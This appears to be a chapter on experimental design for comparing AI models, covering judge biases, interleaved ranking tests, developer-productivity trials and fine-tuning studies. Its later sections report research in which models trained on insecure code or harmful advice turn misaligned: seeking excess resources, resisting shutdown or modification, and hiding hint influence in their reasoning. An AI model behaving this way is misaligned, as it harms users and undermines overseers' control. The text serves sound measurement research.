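Two models from different companies write in different styles, and a judge may find one model's mistakes easier to spot. Give each arm its own $s$ and $f$, and let a bar stand for the average over the two arms. The measured gap is then exactly

$$m_A-m_B = (\bar s-\bar f)(p_A-p_B) + \bar p\,(s_A-s_B) + (1-\bar p)(f_A-f_B).$$

The first term is the true gap after shrinkage. The other two are interactions, which can produce a measured gap between equally good models. If both models give bad answers 40 per cent of the time, but the judge catches 77 per cent of one model's bad answers and 67 per cent of the other's, the measured rates are 30.8 and 26.8 per cent, and the second model seems 4 points better. It would still seem slightly better if its true rate were 44 per cent, because its measured rate would be 29.5 per cent.

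When bad answers are rare, as in many safety tests, wrongly flagged good answers matter more. If the true rate is 2 per cent for both models, the same 10-point difference in $s$ creates a false gap of 0.2 points, while a 1-point difference in $f$ creates a false gap of almost 1 point, about half the true rate.

The most studied cause of unequal errors is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported an early case in 2023. Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 per cent higher and Claude v1 gave its own about 25 per cent higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to determine whether this was bias.

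A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so more data of the same kind would not have shown whether it was biased. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this objection to earlier tests that only asked a model to compare its own text with another's. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addressed the problem by using other models as reference judges. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 60 per cent of pairs and the reference judges pick the same model's answer in 55 per cent. The first 5 points above an even split would count as quality, and the other 5 as self-preference. The reference judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, chosen partly for their low cost. Any bias they share with the judge under test would be counted as quality.

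The obvious precaution is to use a judge unrelated to either arm. Kaplan's judge was a Llama model, so it was unrelated to the Qwen versions it scored but not to the Llama versions. *Beyond the Surface* found that self-preference depends on the style of the answers and on the data used in the later stages of the judge's training. A judge from a third company may therefore still favour one arm if it was trained on similar data to that arm. Removing the models' names from the answers may not prevent this, because the style remains.

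Judges also tend to favour longer answers. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 by padding 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list already in each answer. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in only 2. These choices were wrong because the padding added no information. In ordinary comparisons, a longer answer may be better because it covers more, so, as with self-preference, it is hard to tell bias from a real difference in quality. *Beyond the Surface* limited answer length, which controls the bias but also stops a model from giving a long answer where one would help.

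An experimenter can check for any of these biases by having people label a sample of answers from each arm and working out $s$ and $f$ separately for each. This takes a lot of labelling. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a judge catches 77 per cent of one model's bad answers and 67 per cent of the other's, the experimenter would need about 310 answers from each model that people had labelled bad.

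### Order effects and swapping the answers

A judge that compares two answers has to read one first, and the order often affects the verdict. The usual way to measure this is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and count how often the verdicts disagree.

| Source | Judges | Pairs with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) | 3 | 25%, 44% and 76% |
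| *LLMAdBench* (2026) | 8 | 31% on average, 24% at best |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) | 4 | 24% to 53% |

A judge forced to pick a winner by tossing a coin would contradict itself half the time. The worst judge in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, DeepSeek-V3.1, was no more consistent than that. The 76 per cent figure is for a small Llama model from 2024. Chance alone would not produce so many contradictions, so that model's verdicts must have depended heavily on the order.

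Studies from 2023 and 2024 mostly found judges favouring the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) found three newer judges favouring the second, by very different amounts. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries, it chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. For GPT-4o-mini the counts were 273 and 27, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash 68 and 38. An experimenter therefore can't correct for order with one standard figure for all judges.

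Averaging the judge's verdicts from the two orders is the closest thing in AI evaluation to Fizeau's exchange of tubes. Let $d$ be the judge's preference for answer A on its merits, and $b$ its preference for whichever answer comes second. The judge favours A by $d+b$ when A is second and by $d-b$ when A is first, so the average is $d$.

However, the cancellation is less complete than this suggests, because verdicts are wins and losses. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, and A's is really better in 60 of them. In 70 pairs the judge decides on merit, giving A 42 wins and B 28. In the other 30 it picks whichever answer comes second.

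| | Wins for A | Wins for B |
|---|---|---|
| On merit alone | 60 | 40 |
| A always second | 72 | 28 |
| A always first | 42 | 58 |
| Average of both orders | 57 | 43 |

With a fixed order, the judge either exaggerates A's lead or reverses it. Averaging over both orders restores A's lead, but only to 14 wins instead of 20. The 30 pairs decided by order now count as ties, which shrinks the lead just as a judge's missed errors do.

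Discarding those pairs would leave A with 42 of 70 wins, the correct 60 per cent. This works only because A deserved the same share of the discarded pairs as of the rest. Judges are probably more easily swayed by order when two answers are about equally good. If A and B had deserved 15 wins each in those 30 pairs, A's true total would be 57 of 100, and discarding the pairs would exaggerate its lead.

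Showing each pair once and tossing a coin for the order takes half as many judgements as showing it in both orders. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) says random shuffling is enough if the aim is only to improve correlation. In the example, shuffling would also give A 57 wins on average, but the coin tosses would move the total by about 2.7 wins in a typical run. Showing each pair in both orders removes this noise.

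Many judges are also allowed to call a pair equal, which can make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose that of 100 pairs, a judge picks the same answer in both orders 50 times, picks opposite answers 10 times, calls the pair equal in only one order 25 times and calls it equal in both orders 15 times. The judge reversed its choice on only 10 per cent of the pairs, but the order affected its verdict on 35 per cent. For this reason, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* recommends no single figure and defines separate rates for reversals, all disagreements and stable ties.

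Swapping the order of two answers can't remove a bias toward a feature of the answers themselves. A judge that prefers long answers will choose the longer one in either position, and the experimenter will count this as a consistent verdict. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that other biases remained after balancing the order.

Scoring each answer separately against a written list of criteria avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. When *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared a fixed order of criteria with a balanced one, the top-ranked answer changed in 21 to 38 per cent of cases, even with the judge that had the smallest overall bias. Although every answer was scored against the same list in the same order, the effect did not cancel because it differed from answer to answer.

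### Two search rankings in one list

When the public does the judging, companies usually run an *A/B test*, which shows two random groups of users different versions of a product. The groups have to be large because people differ widely in what they want and how much they spend. *Interleaving* shows both versions to the same person at once.

In *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe how the holiday-rental company Airbnb uses an interleaved test to compare two programs for ordering its search results. A/B tests are especially slow there because users typically travel only twice a year and may search for several days before booking.

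1. Both ranking programs receive the search and return their own lists.
2. A coin toss decides which program goes first.
3. The software takes the highest listing from each program that is not yet in the merged list. If the two listings differ, they enter the merged list as a pair, in the order set by the coin, and the software records which program supplied each one.
4. If both programs offer the same listing, it enters once and belongs to neither.
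5. The software repeats steps 3 and 4 until the list is full.
6. When the user books a listing from a pair, the program that supplied it scores a win.

Here is a small example with listings a to g. The letters C and T mark the current program and the proposed one.

| Place | Current program | Proposed program | Merged list, C first | Merged list, T first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | a (C) | b (T) |
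| 2 | b | c | b (T) | a (C) |
| 3 | c | a | c | c |
| 4 | d | f | d (C) | f (T) |
| 5 | e | g | f (T) | d (C) |

Someone who books listing b gives the proposed program a win, and someone who books c favours neither. Each user counts as one vote for the program they gave more wins, and the result is the difference in votes divided by the number of users. A user's budget, dates and fussiness affect both programs together. The coin toss evens out the advantage of a higher place on the page, so someone clicking at random would favour neither program. Airbnb checks this in every experiment, and in one the two programs differed by 0.01 per cent in how often their listings came first.

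With interleaving, Airbnb needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test for similar statistical power. In one trial, the proposed program moved a random listing to the top of the page. The A/B test took weeks to show that this reduced bookings, while interleaving showed it with one day's data from a fraction of the users. The food-delivery company DoorDash has collected similar figures, ranging from roughly 10 times the sensitivity of an A/B test at Wikimedia and Etsy to as much as 500 times at DoorDash itself. The companies measured their own systems, and they compared different products and kinds of user behaviour.

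These gains are far larger than the factor of two that Wang found for sharing questions between language models. Sharing users is probably only part of the reason. In an A/B test, someone who would have booked a room either way tells the company nothing about which ranking is better. In an interleaved list, the same person chooses between the two programs' suggestions, so their booking is evidence about which ranking is better.

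Interleaving may give a different result from an A/B test because it measures a choice between suggestions, whereas an A/B test measures how many people book. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods at Airbnb for 29 proposed rankings. The results agreed in direction 82 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.6. Airbnb therefore uses interleaving to decide which proposals deserve an A/B test.

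One of the disagreements shows how the two arms can affect each other. A proposed program showed slightly less attractive listings to serve a second goal. Users who saw only its list booked as often as before. When the merged list put its listings next to the current program's, users chose the current program's more attractive ones, so the interleaving test showed a large loss.

The method of assigning credit can also distort the result. The older *team-draft* method assigns every listing to one program, even if both ranked it in the same place. Suppose one program orders three listings A, B, C and the other orders them B, A, C. Both put C last, but a coin toss decides which one gets credit for any click on it. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) proves that the expected result can then differ from the true difference in click rates. Airbnb's version gives neither program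 credit for clicks on C.

Airbnb also has a method that avoids merging the lists. It runs both programs but shows each user only one list, then checks where the other program ranked the listing the user booked. The method needed about a fifteenth of the traffic of an A/B test with the company's main measure, and about a hundredth with its most sensitive one. It gave wrong results when one program was much better at learning from the user's recent clicks. Both programs had access to the same clicks, so the better learner could benefit from interest that the other program's results had aroused.

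### Carry-over from one condition to the next

One program can benefit from what happened under the other. This kind of carry-over is a much bigger problem when people do long tasks. A merged list can hold both programs' suggestions, but a programmer can fix a particular bug for the first time only once. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new AI model. It warns that engineers who have already seen a task do it much better, and calls for different engineers each time.

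Reversing the order for half of the people removes carry-over only if it is equal in both directions. Suppose a task takes 10 hours by hand and 8 hours with AI, a true saving of 20 per cent. If any second attempt takes half as long as a first one, the two orders balance:

| | By hand | With AI | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first | 10 hours | 4 hours | |
| With AI first | 5 hours | 8 hours | |
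| Average | 7.5 hours | 6 hours | 20% |

But someone who let the AI do most of the work may have learned less from it. If working by hand after working with AI takes 7 hours instead of 5, the average time by hand rises to 8.5 hours and the apparent saving rises to 29 per cent. Swapping the order of two answers shown to an AI judge avoids this problem, because the experimenter can start a fresh copy of the judge that has no record of the first reading.

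### METR's developer trials

METR, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, avoided repeated tasks in a trial with 16 experienced developers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They worked on large open-source projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. Each developer listed real tasks from the project and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to one condition or the other, and the developers recorded the time they spent.

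The two arms therefore shared the developers and their projects but not the tasks. Each task was equally likely to fall in either arm, but with only 246 tasks, the arms still differed by chance. Tasks with AI took 34 per cent longer on average, but the developers had predicted before the assignment that those tasks would be somewhat harder. The researchers used the predictions to adjust for this. Recht (2025) explains in *are developers finally out of a job* that their model multiplies each prediction by a random factor and by a constant that depends on whether the work was done with AI. The ratio of the two constants, which is the effect of AI, was 1.19, or 19 per cent more time.

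The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, when it had slowed them down. They misjudged this even though they had worked both with and without AI, so asking people which system helped them more is a poor substitute for timing them.

Recht objects that the analysis assumes the assignment of one task has no effect on the time taken by another, and that this does not hold in this trial. The same person does all of the tasks, so a developer might learn about part of the project while fixing one bug by hand and then fix the next one faster with AI. The developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning the assignments. If they did the tasks without AI first, while they were fresh, AI would look worse than it was. None of them reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out.

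The researchers checked for one kind of carry-over, growing skill with the AI tools. Excluding up to the first eight of each developer's AI-assisted tasks made little difference, and they saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor, the main tool. Beyond 50 hours, AI seemed to save time, but there was too little data for a firm conclusion.

Randomisation also could not control which tasks the developers put forward. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, described holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI shortens seven to 9 hours each and the other three to 2 hours each, a total saving of 31 per cent. If the developer holds back those three, the trial will measure a saving of 10 per cent, even if it assigns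 the rest fairly.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers used AI agents routinely. In February, METR (2026) explained why the design could no longer produce reliable results. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One had avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

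| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those for which AI was expected to help most. Any estimate of how much larger depends on guesses about the missing data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) started from an overall speed-up of 6 per cent and raised it to 20 per cent by making assumptions about the missing developers and tasks. The author chose those assumptions to favour a high figure and did not present the 20 per cent as a best guess.

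Some problems arose after the random assignment. Developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others started a second task while an agent worked on the first, so they could not say how much time either had taken. Some also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the times no longer measured the same work.

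METR considered assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. This would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but those who disliked working without AI would have even more reason not to take part. The comparison would also need more developers, because the same people would no longer work in both arms.

In November 2026 METR tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making the same program run faster, each with one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Each person did the task once, so there was no carry-over, and nobody could choose an easier task. But differences between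 the people no longer cancelled, because each person used only one model, and the factor of 1.8 applies to a single task that may have suited one model better.

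## Comparing two versions of one model, and checking that disturbances cancel

Two models of different generations, such as Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, differ in so many ways that a comparison can show which does better but seldom why. Two versions of one model have the same architecture, vocabulary and earlier training. They can run on the same server, and an experimenter can make them differ in a single ingredient. This is the AI comparison closest to Fizeau's two beams, which followed the same route and differed only in direction.

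The usual way to produce such a pair is *fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training on a few thousand chosen examples. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, leaves the model's original weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. One server can therefore hold the original model and several fine-tuned versions at once, all sharing the same processor and software.

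### Matched training sets

Jan Betley and colleagues, in work that appeared in *Nature* in 2026, fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. To narrow down its cause, Betley and colleagues changed one part of the training examples at a time. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the three sets:

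| Training set | The user's request | The answer in the training example | Misaligned on ordinary questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

The secure set shares its requests with the insecure set, so training on programming can't by itself explain the misalignment. The educational set shares the insecure code, so the code alone can't explain it either. That leaves the combination of an innocent request and a harmful answer. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational set does no damage because the model can make sense of the insecure code without assuming bad intentions.

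*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied the same idea to advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and gave each one a correct answer, an answer with obvious mistakes and an answer with subtle mistakes. Both kinds of mistake caused misalignment, and the subtle ones caused slightly more.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful training sets and on a harmless counterpart of each, making 104 pairs. They measured each shift as a fraction of how much worse the original model could have got. A model that went from 20 to 60 per cent bad answers would score 0.5, because it rose by 40 of a possible 80 points. The models trained on harmful data averaged 0.233 and those trained on harmless data averaged −0.023. On tests of ability, the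 first group lost 1.4 points and the second gained 0.1, a difference too small to account for the bad answers.

One harmless version, a Ministral model fine-tuned on secure code, still did badly. It scored 0.275, while no other control scored above 0.090. The secure set may have been a poor match for the insecure set. Domingues and colleagues say that the two sets share only their subject and format, whereas Dubiński and colleagues, who include Betley, say that both use the same requests. If the requests differ, part of the insecure set's effect on this model may come from training on code in general.

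Even when the questions are matched, the answers can differ in more than harmfulness. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This produced emergent misalignment, while training on a matched set of popular tastes did not. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried something similar with a small Llama model, 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Harmful answers are usually also uncommon ones, so a control set of ordinary, correct answers differs from the harmful set in both respects. None of the pairs in the table above separates the effect of harmfulness from the effect of unusualness.

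### Prompts that differ in one detail

Two arms can share even their weights if only the prompt differs. Researchers use such pairs to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) prefaced the question with a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The experimenters chose that answer at random from those the model had not picked the first time, because a hint that matched the model's first answer could not have changed it.

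In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 open models 498 questions, each once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or 29 per cent of the hinted runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 40 to 90 per cent of these cases, depending on the model.

Young's total of 41,832 runs works out to exactly one run of each version for each model. The temperature was zero, but answers can vary even then, so some might have changed without any hint. Asking the plain question a second time would have shown how many.

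A hint also makes the prompt longer, and the extra words might have an effect whatever they mean. A dummy sentence can test for this. Tan and colleagues added a note to every insecure-code training example, telling the model that the code it wrote often had a subtle error. When they later prompted the fine-tuned model without the note, it showed much less emergent misalignment. A placebo note with very similar wording, but no mention of errors, did not have this effect.

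Discarding a model's answers after the experiment can undo the matching between conditions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) kept the wording of a set of harmful answers fixed and changed only whether the prompt presented them as demonstrations or as a document. If a filter for incoherence removed more of the model's answers under one presentation, the remaining answers would no longer be comparable. The main analysis therefore kept every filtered answer in the total and counted it as not misaligned. This may understate both misalignment rates, but it keeps the questions the same for both presentations.

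### Harmful advice at known doses

Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), whose judge the previous section examined, used a matched control and also tested the measurement itself. Kaplan started from 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, and mixed the two kinds of answer in fixed proportions. The share of harmful answers is a *known dose*, a deliberate change of known strength. It corresponds to the speed of the water in Fizeau's tubes, because increasing it should increase the reading.

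Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, received eleven doses from 0 to 100 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, received four. Every dose used the same questions and amount of training, and each larger dose contained all the harmful answers from the smaller ones.

The test questions were unrelated to medicine. Thirty of them, each in six wordings, tested whether the model would turn down more resources, access or influence than its task required. Kaplan called this the self-interest test. Another thirty tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 were plainly harmful requests that it should refuse. The judge labelled each reply as aligned or not. The shift at a given dose is the change in the share of aligned replies, compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

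The unmodified model might seem the more natural control, but fine-tuning changes a model even when every example is correct. Correct medical advice alone made Llama refuse 19 points fewer harmful requests. It cost Qwen 31 points with reasoning switched off, and 9 points, which could have been chance, with reasoning on. In that last case, the refusal rates were as follows:

| Qwen with reasoning on | Harmful requests refused |
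|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% |
| Correct advice only | 78.6% |
| Harmful advice only | 62.3% |

Fine-tuning on harmful advice appears to lower the score by 25 points when compared with the unmodified model, but the drop from the matched control is 16 points. Fine-tuning of any kind accounts for the other 9.

The wrong control can also hide a shift. With reasoning off, the unmodified Qwen gave the aligned answer to 82.8 per cent of the self-interest questions, the correct-advice version to 87.8 per cent and the version with a quarter harmful advice to 83.1 per cent. Anyone who compared the last of these with the unmodified model would have found no change. (The two differences of about 5 points are themselves near the limit of what the test could detect.)

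Kaplan also read the models' internal activations with published software that tracks traits such as power-seeking. Correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and harmful advice then added a further shift about half as large. The correct-advice version behaved no worse on the self-interest test, so without the matched control that reading would have been a false alarm.

In a second training set, of financial advice, the risky and prudent answers were less closely matched. Only the risky answers were available, so Kaplan had another model write prudent ones of similar length and tone. Risky advice lowered Llama's aligned rate by 41 points and Qwen's by 6, but some of this could come from differences in style between the two writers.

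### Null tests and the smallest detectable shift

Before looking for shifts, Kaplan ran a *null test*, which compares an arm with itself. All 40 arms answered every question twice. The true difference between two samples from one arm is zero, but on self-interest the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance.

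Scoring the same replies a second time showed that the judge contributed only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise. Most of the rest came from variation in the models' own answers. More questions would therefore improve the test far more than a better judge would.

Kaplan used the noise to calculate the smallest shift that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

| Arms compared | Self-interest | Harmful requests |
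|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | about 3 points | 11–15 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8 points | 22–23 points |
| Llama | 8–11 points | about 20 points |

The measurement is least noisy for Qwen with reasoning on, because it then gives the aligned answer about 95 per cent of the time, so its answers vary little. It is noisiest for harmful requests because there were only 35 of them, each in one wording. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

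A null test can detect only random variation from sources that differ between its two samples, so two samples from one server cannot show how much results vary between servers. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different server instances (separately rented copies of the same set-up), its self-interest score varied by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest shift the test could detect. Most of the Qwen versions tested with reasoning on ran on different instances from their control, so Kaplan warns against drawing conclusions from shifts of that size.

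Training also introduces random variation, which you can't measure by collecting repeated answers from one fine-tuned model. Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with a different random seed. At a dose of 100 per cent, the shift for Qwen with reasoning on was 12.1 points in the first run and 12.4 in the second. For Llama, it was 31 points and then 25.

Other experiments were much less repeatable. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction meant to stop it from adopting his identity. Under one later prompt, some of the resulting models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so in 90 per cent of their answers. Comparing just two of these training runs could have shown almost any gap. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their versions only once, and they note that their confidence intervals exclude this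 variation.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had tried a more demanding null test a month earlier. Kaplan tested whether methods of running a model more efficiently make its answers worse. In one of these methods, speculative decoding, a faster model drafts several tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. The strict version of the acceptance rule preserves the full model's probabilities exactly, apart from rounding, so the answers should be just as good on average even though they pass through a lot of extra software.

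During development, this test exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. Sampling the original model twice would have missed both, because the original model doesn't use that software. In the final experiment, the test gave +0.05 for a Qwen model and −0.14 for Llama on a seven-point scale. The Llama figure was just outside the range expected from chance, and Kaplan could not explain it.

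The September study also used known doses, which were two shortcuts that skip some of the model's layers. The shortcuts had caused losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier measurements, and they caused losses of 1.07 and 1.67 points in the new ones. The test ranked the two correctly, but the losses were more than one and a half times as large as predicted, probably because the new questions included harder problems and the model's words were now sampled with some randomness. A known dose shows that a test responds, but the size of the response may not carry over to other questions or settings.

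### The same models with reasoning on and off

With its reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist harmful training almost completely. Kaplan then switched the reasoning off and asked the same versions the same self-interest questions.

| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
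| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75 per cent harmful data, the shift was about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 with it off, and the weights were the same. The same version gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off.

The 30-point figure may be somewhat high. In two later experiments that repeated the measurement without reasoning, the shifts were 21 and 23 points, still far above 1 point.

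Both arms in each comparison had the same reasoning setting. It could not favour one arm as a faster server for one model would, but the difference between them still depended on it. Switching reasoning on raised the aligned rate of the correct-advice version by 9 points, from 87.8 to 96.6 per cent, and that of the 75 per cent version by 38 points, from 57.4 to 95.4. The shared setting did not cancel because it acted mainly on the arm with the harmful training.

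Part of the effect arises because scores near the top of the scale have little room to differ. The fall from 87.8 to 57.4 per cent is a shift of 1.7 in log-odds. The same shift starting from 96.6 per cent would end at about 84 per cent, a drop of 12 points. The measured drop was a tenth of that, so the limited room at the top can't explain the whole effect.

Kaplan offers two other explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also allow the developer's original safety training to take effect again. Only 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift at 75 per cent from 21 points to 5. Filling the same space with rows of dots or a repeated stock sentence reduced it from 23 points to 15, though that result could be chance. The reasoning did not seem to be covering up bad intentions, because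 less than 2 per cent of the replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

Both results are correct for the setting that produced them. A safety test with reasoning on applies to people who use the model that way, but many operators shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. Kaplan recommends testing both ways and reporting the difference.

### Reporting "no change"

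When a test can't distinguish a shift of 1.2 points from zero, there may have been no change, or the test may have been too weak to detect one. An *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90 per cent confidence interval, distinguishes between these cases. Statisticians use 90 per cent because they run two tests at the 5 per cent level, one for whether the shift is below the range and one for whether it is above.

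These are some of the self-interest comparisons in which Kaplan detected nothing:

| Comparison | Measured shift | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful against correct advice | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Llama: prudent financial against correct medical advice | −1.4 | −6.4 to +3.4 | ±6.4 |
| Llama: correct medical advice against unmodified | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | ±8.6 |
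| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful against correct advice | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |

The first two shifts are almost the same size, but the bound is more than twice as wide for Llama. If 5 points is the smallest change that matters, only the first row supports a claim of no important change. The other rows are inconclusive. Even the first row is less secure because its interval leaves out differences between server instances. Adding 3 points for those would widen the bound to about 6.

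The threshold is most convincing if the experimenter sets it before seeing any results. Kaplan did so in the September study, where a cheaper way of running a model counted as equivalent if its 90 per cent interval lay within 0.3 points of zero on the seven-point scale. In October, Kaplan compared the results with a 5-point threshold but had not fixed it in advance.

The September study also shows how to plan for a given precision. Kaplan sampled the original model twice on each question and compared every cheaper version with the average of the two. If each sample has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference then has a variance of $1.5\sigma^2$ instead of $2\sigma^2$, which makes the standard error 13 per cent smaller. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.84, so 220 questions gave a 95 per cent interval of

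$$\pm 1.96\times\frac{0.84}{\sqrt{220}} = \pm 0.11 \text{ points}.$$

Narrowing it to ±0.05 would have taken about 1,100 questions.

On this test, storing Qwen's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16 changed the average rating by +0.01, well within the threshold. With 3 bits, the average rating fell by 0.70 points, with losses ranging from 0.09 on simple arithmetic to 1.11 on difficult problems. The arithmetic figure is not very informative, because the original model already had top marks on every question and the judge could hardly register a loss. The intervals were also much wider for single subjects. The 4-bit version's result in Chinese, −0.16 with an interval of −0.42 to +0.10, did not establish equivalence.

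A difference can be statistically significant and still count as equivalent. The unexplained −0.14 for Llama had a 95 per cent interval of −0.27 to −0.01, which excludes zero but lies inside ±0.3. There was probably an effect, but it was too small to matter by Kaplan's standard.

### Disturbing the shared path on purpose

A null test can't reveal an interaction, because both of its arms are the same model. They respond alike to a strict judge or an awkward prompt, so the test reads zero even if two different models would respond very differently. Fizeau checked for unequal effects by moving his tubes and putting thick glass in front of one slit while he watched the fringes. An experimenter can check two AI models in a similar way, by changing the machine, the wording or the judge for both and measuring the gap between them again.

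Call the original gap $G_1$ and the gap after the change $G_2$. The true difference between the models is in both, so it drops out:

$$G_2-G_1 = (\text{effect of the change on } A)-(\text{effect of the change on } B).$$

If the shared path works, this value is zero. Random noise will always move it a little, so the experimenter needs a rule for how far from zero to allow. Suppose model A leads model B by 12 points.

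1. Before the check, choose the largest change in the gap that would leave the conclusion standing. A quarter of the gap, or 3 points, is a reasonable choice here.
2. Change one part of the shared path for both models and keep the questions the same.
3. For each question, subtract the old difference between the models from the new one. Average the results to get $G_2-G_1$, and calculate its 90 per cent confidence interval.
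4. The comparison passes if the whole interval lies within ±3 points. It fails if the whole interval lies outside. Otherwise the check is undecided and needs more data.

| Change in the gap | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 points | −1.1 to +2.1 | Pass |
| +0.5 points | −4.6 to +5.6 | Undecided |
| −6.0 points | −7.6 to −4.4 | Fail |

In the middle row, the data are consistent with no change in the gap, but also with a change of 5 points, so reporting only that the gap "did not change significantly" could mislead.

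If the two models are affected equally, the check has an 80 per cent chance of passing when the standard error is about a third of the allowed change, or 1 point in this example. A new judge is the easiest change to test because it can score the existing answers. If the two judges disagree on 5 per cent of each model's answers, in no particular direction, 1,000 questions are enough to reach that standard error.

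Changing the machine or the wording requires new answers, which add their own noise. If two models each solve about half the questions, and their answers have the typical amount of noise that Wang found, the check would take about 5,000 answers from each model under each condition, such as five answers to each of 1,000 questions.

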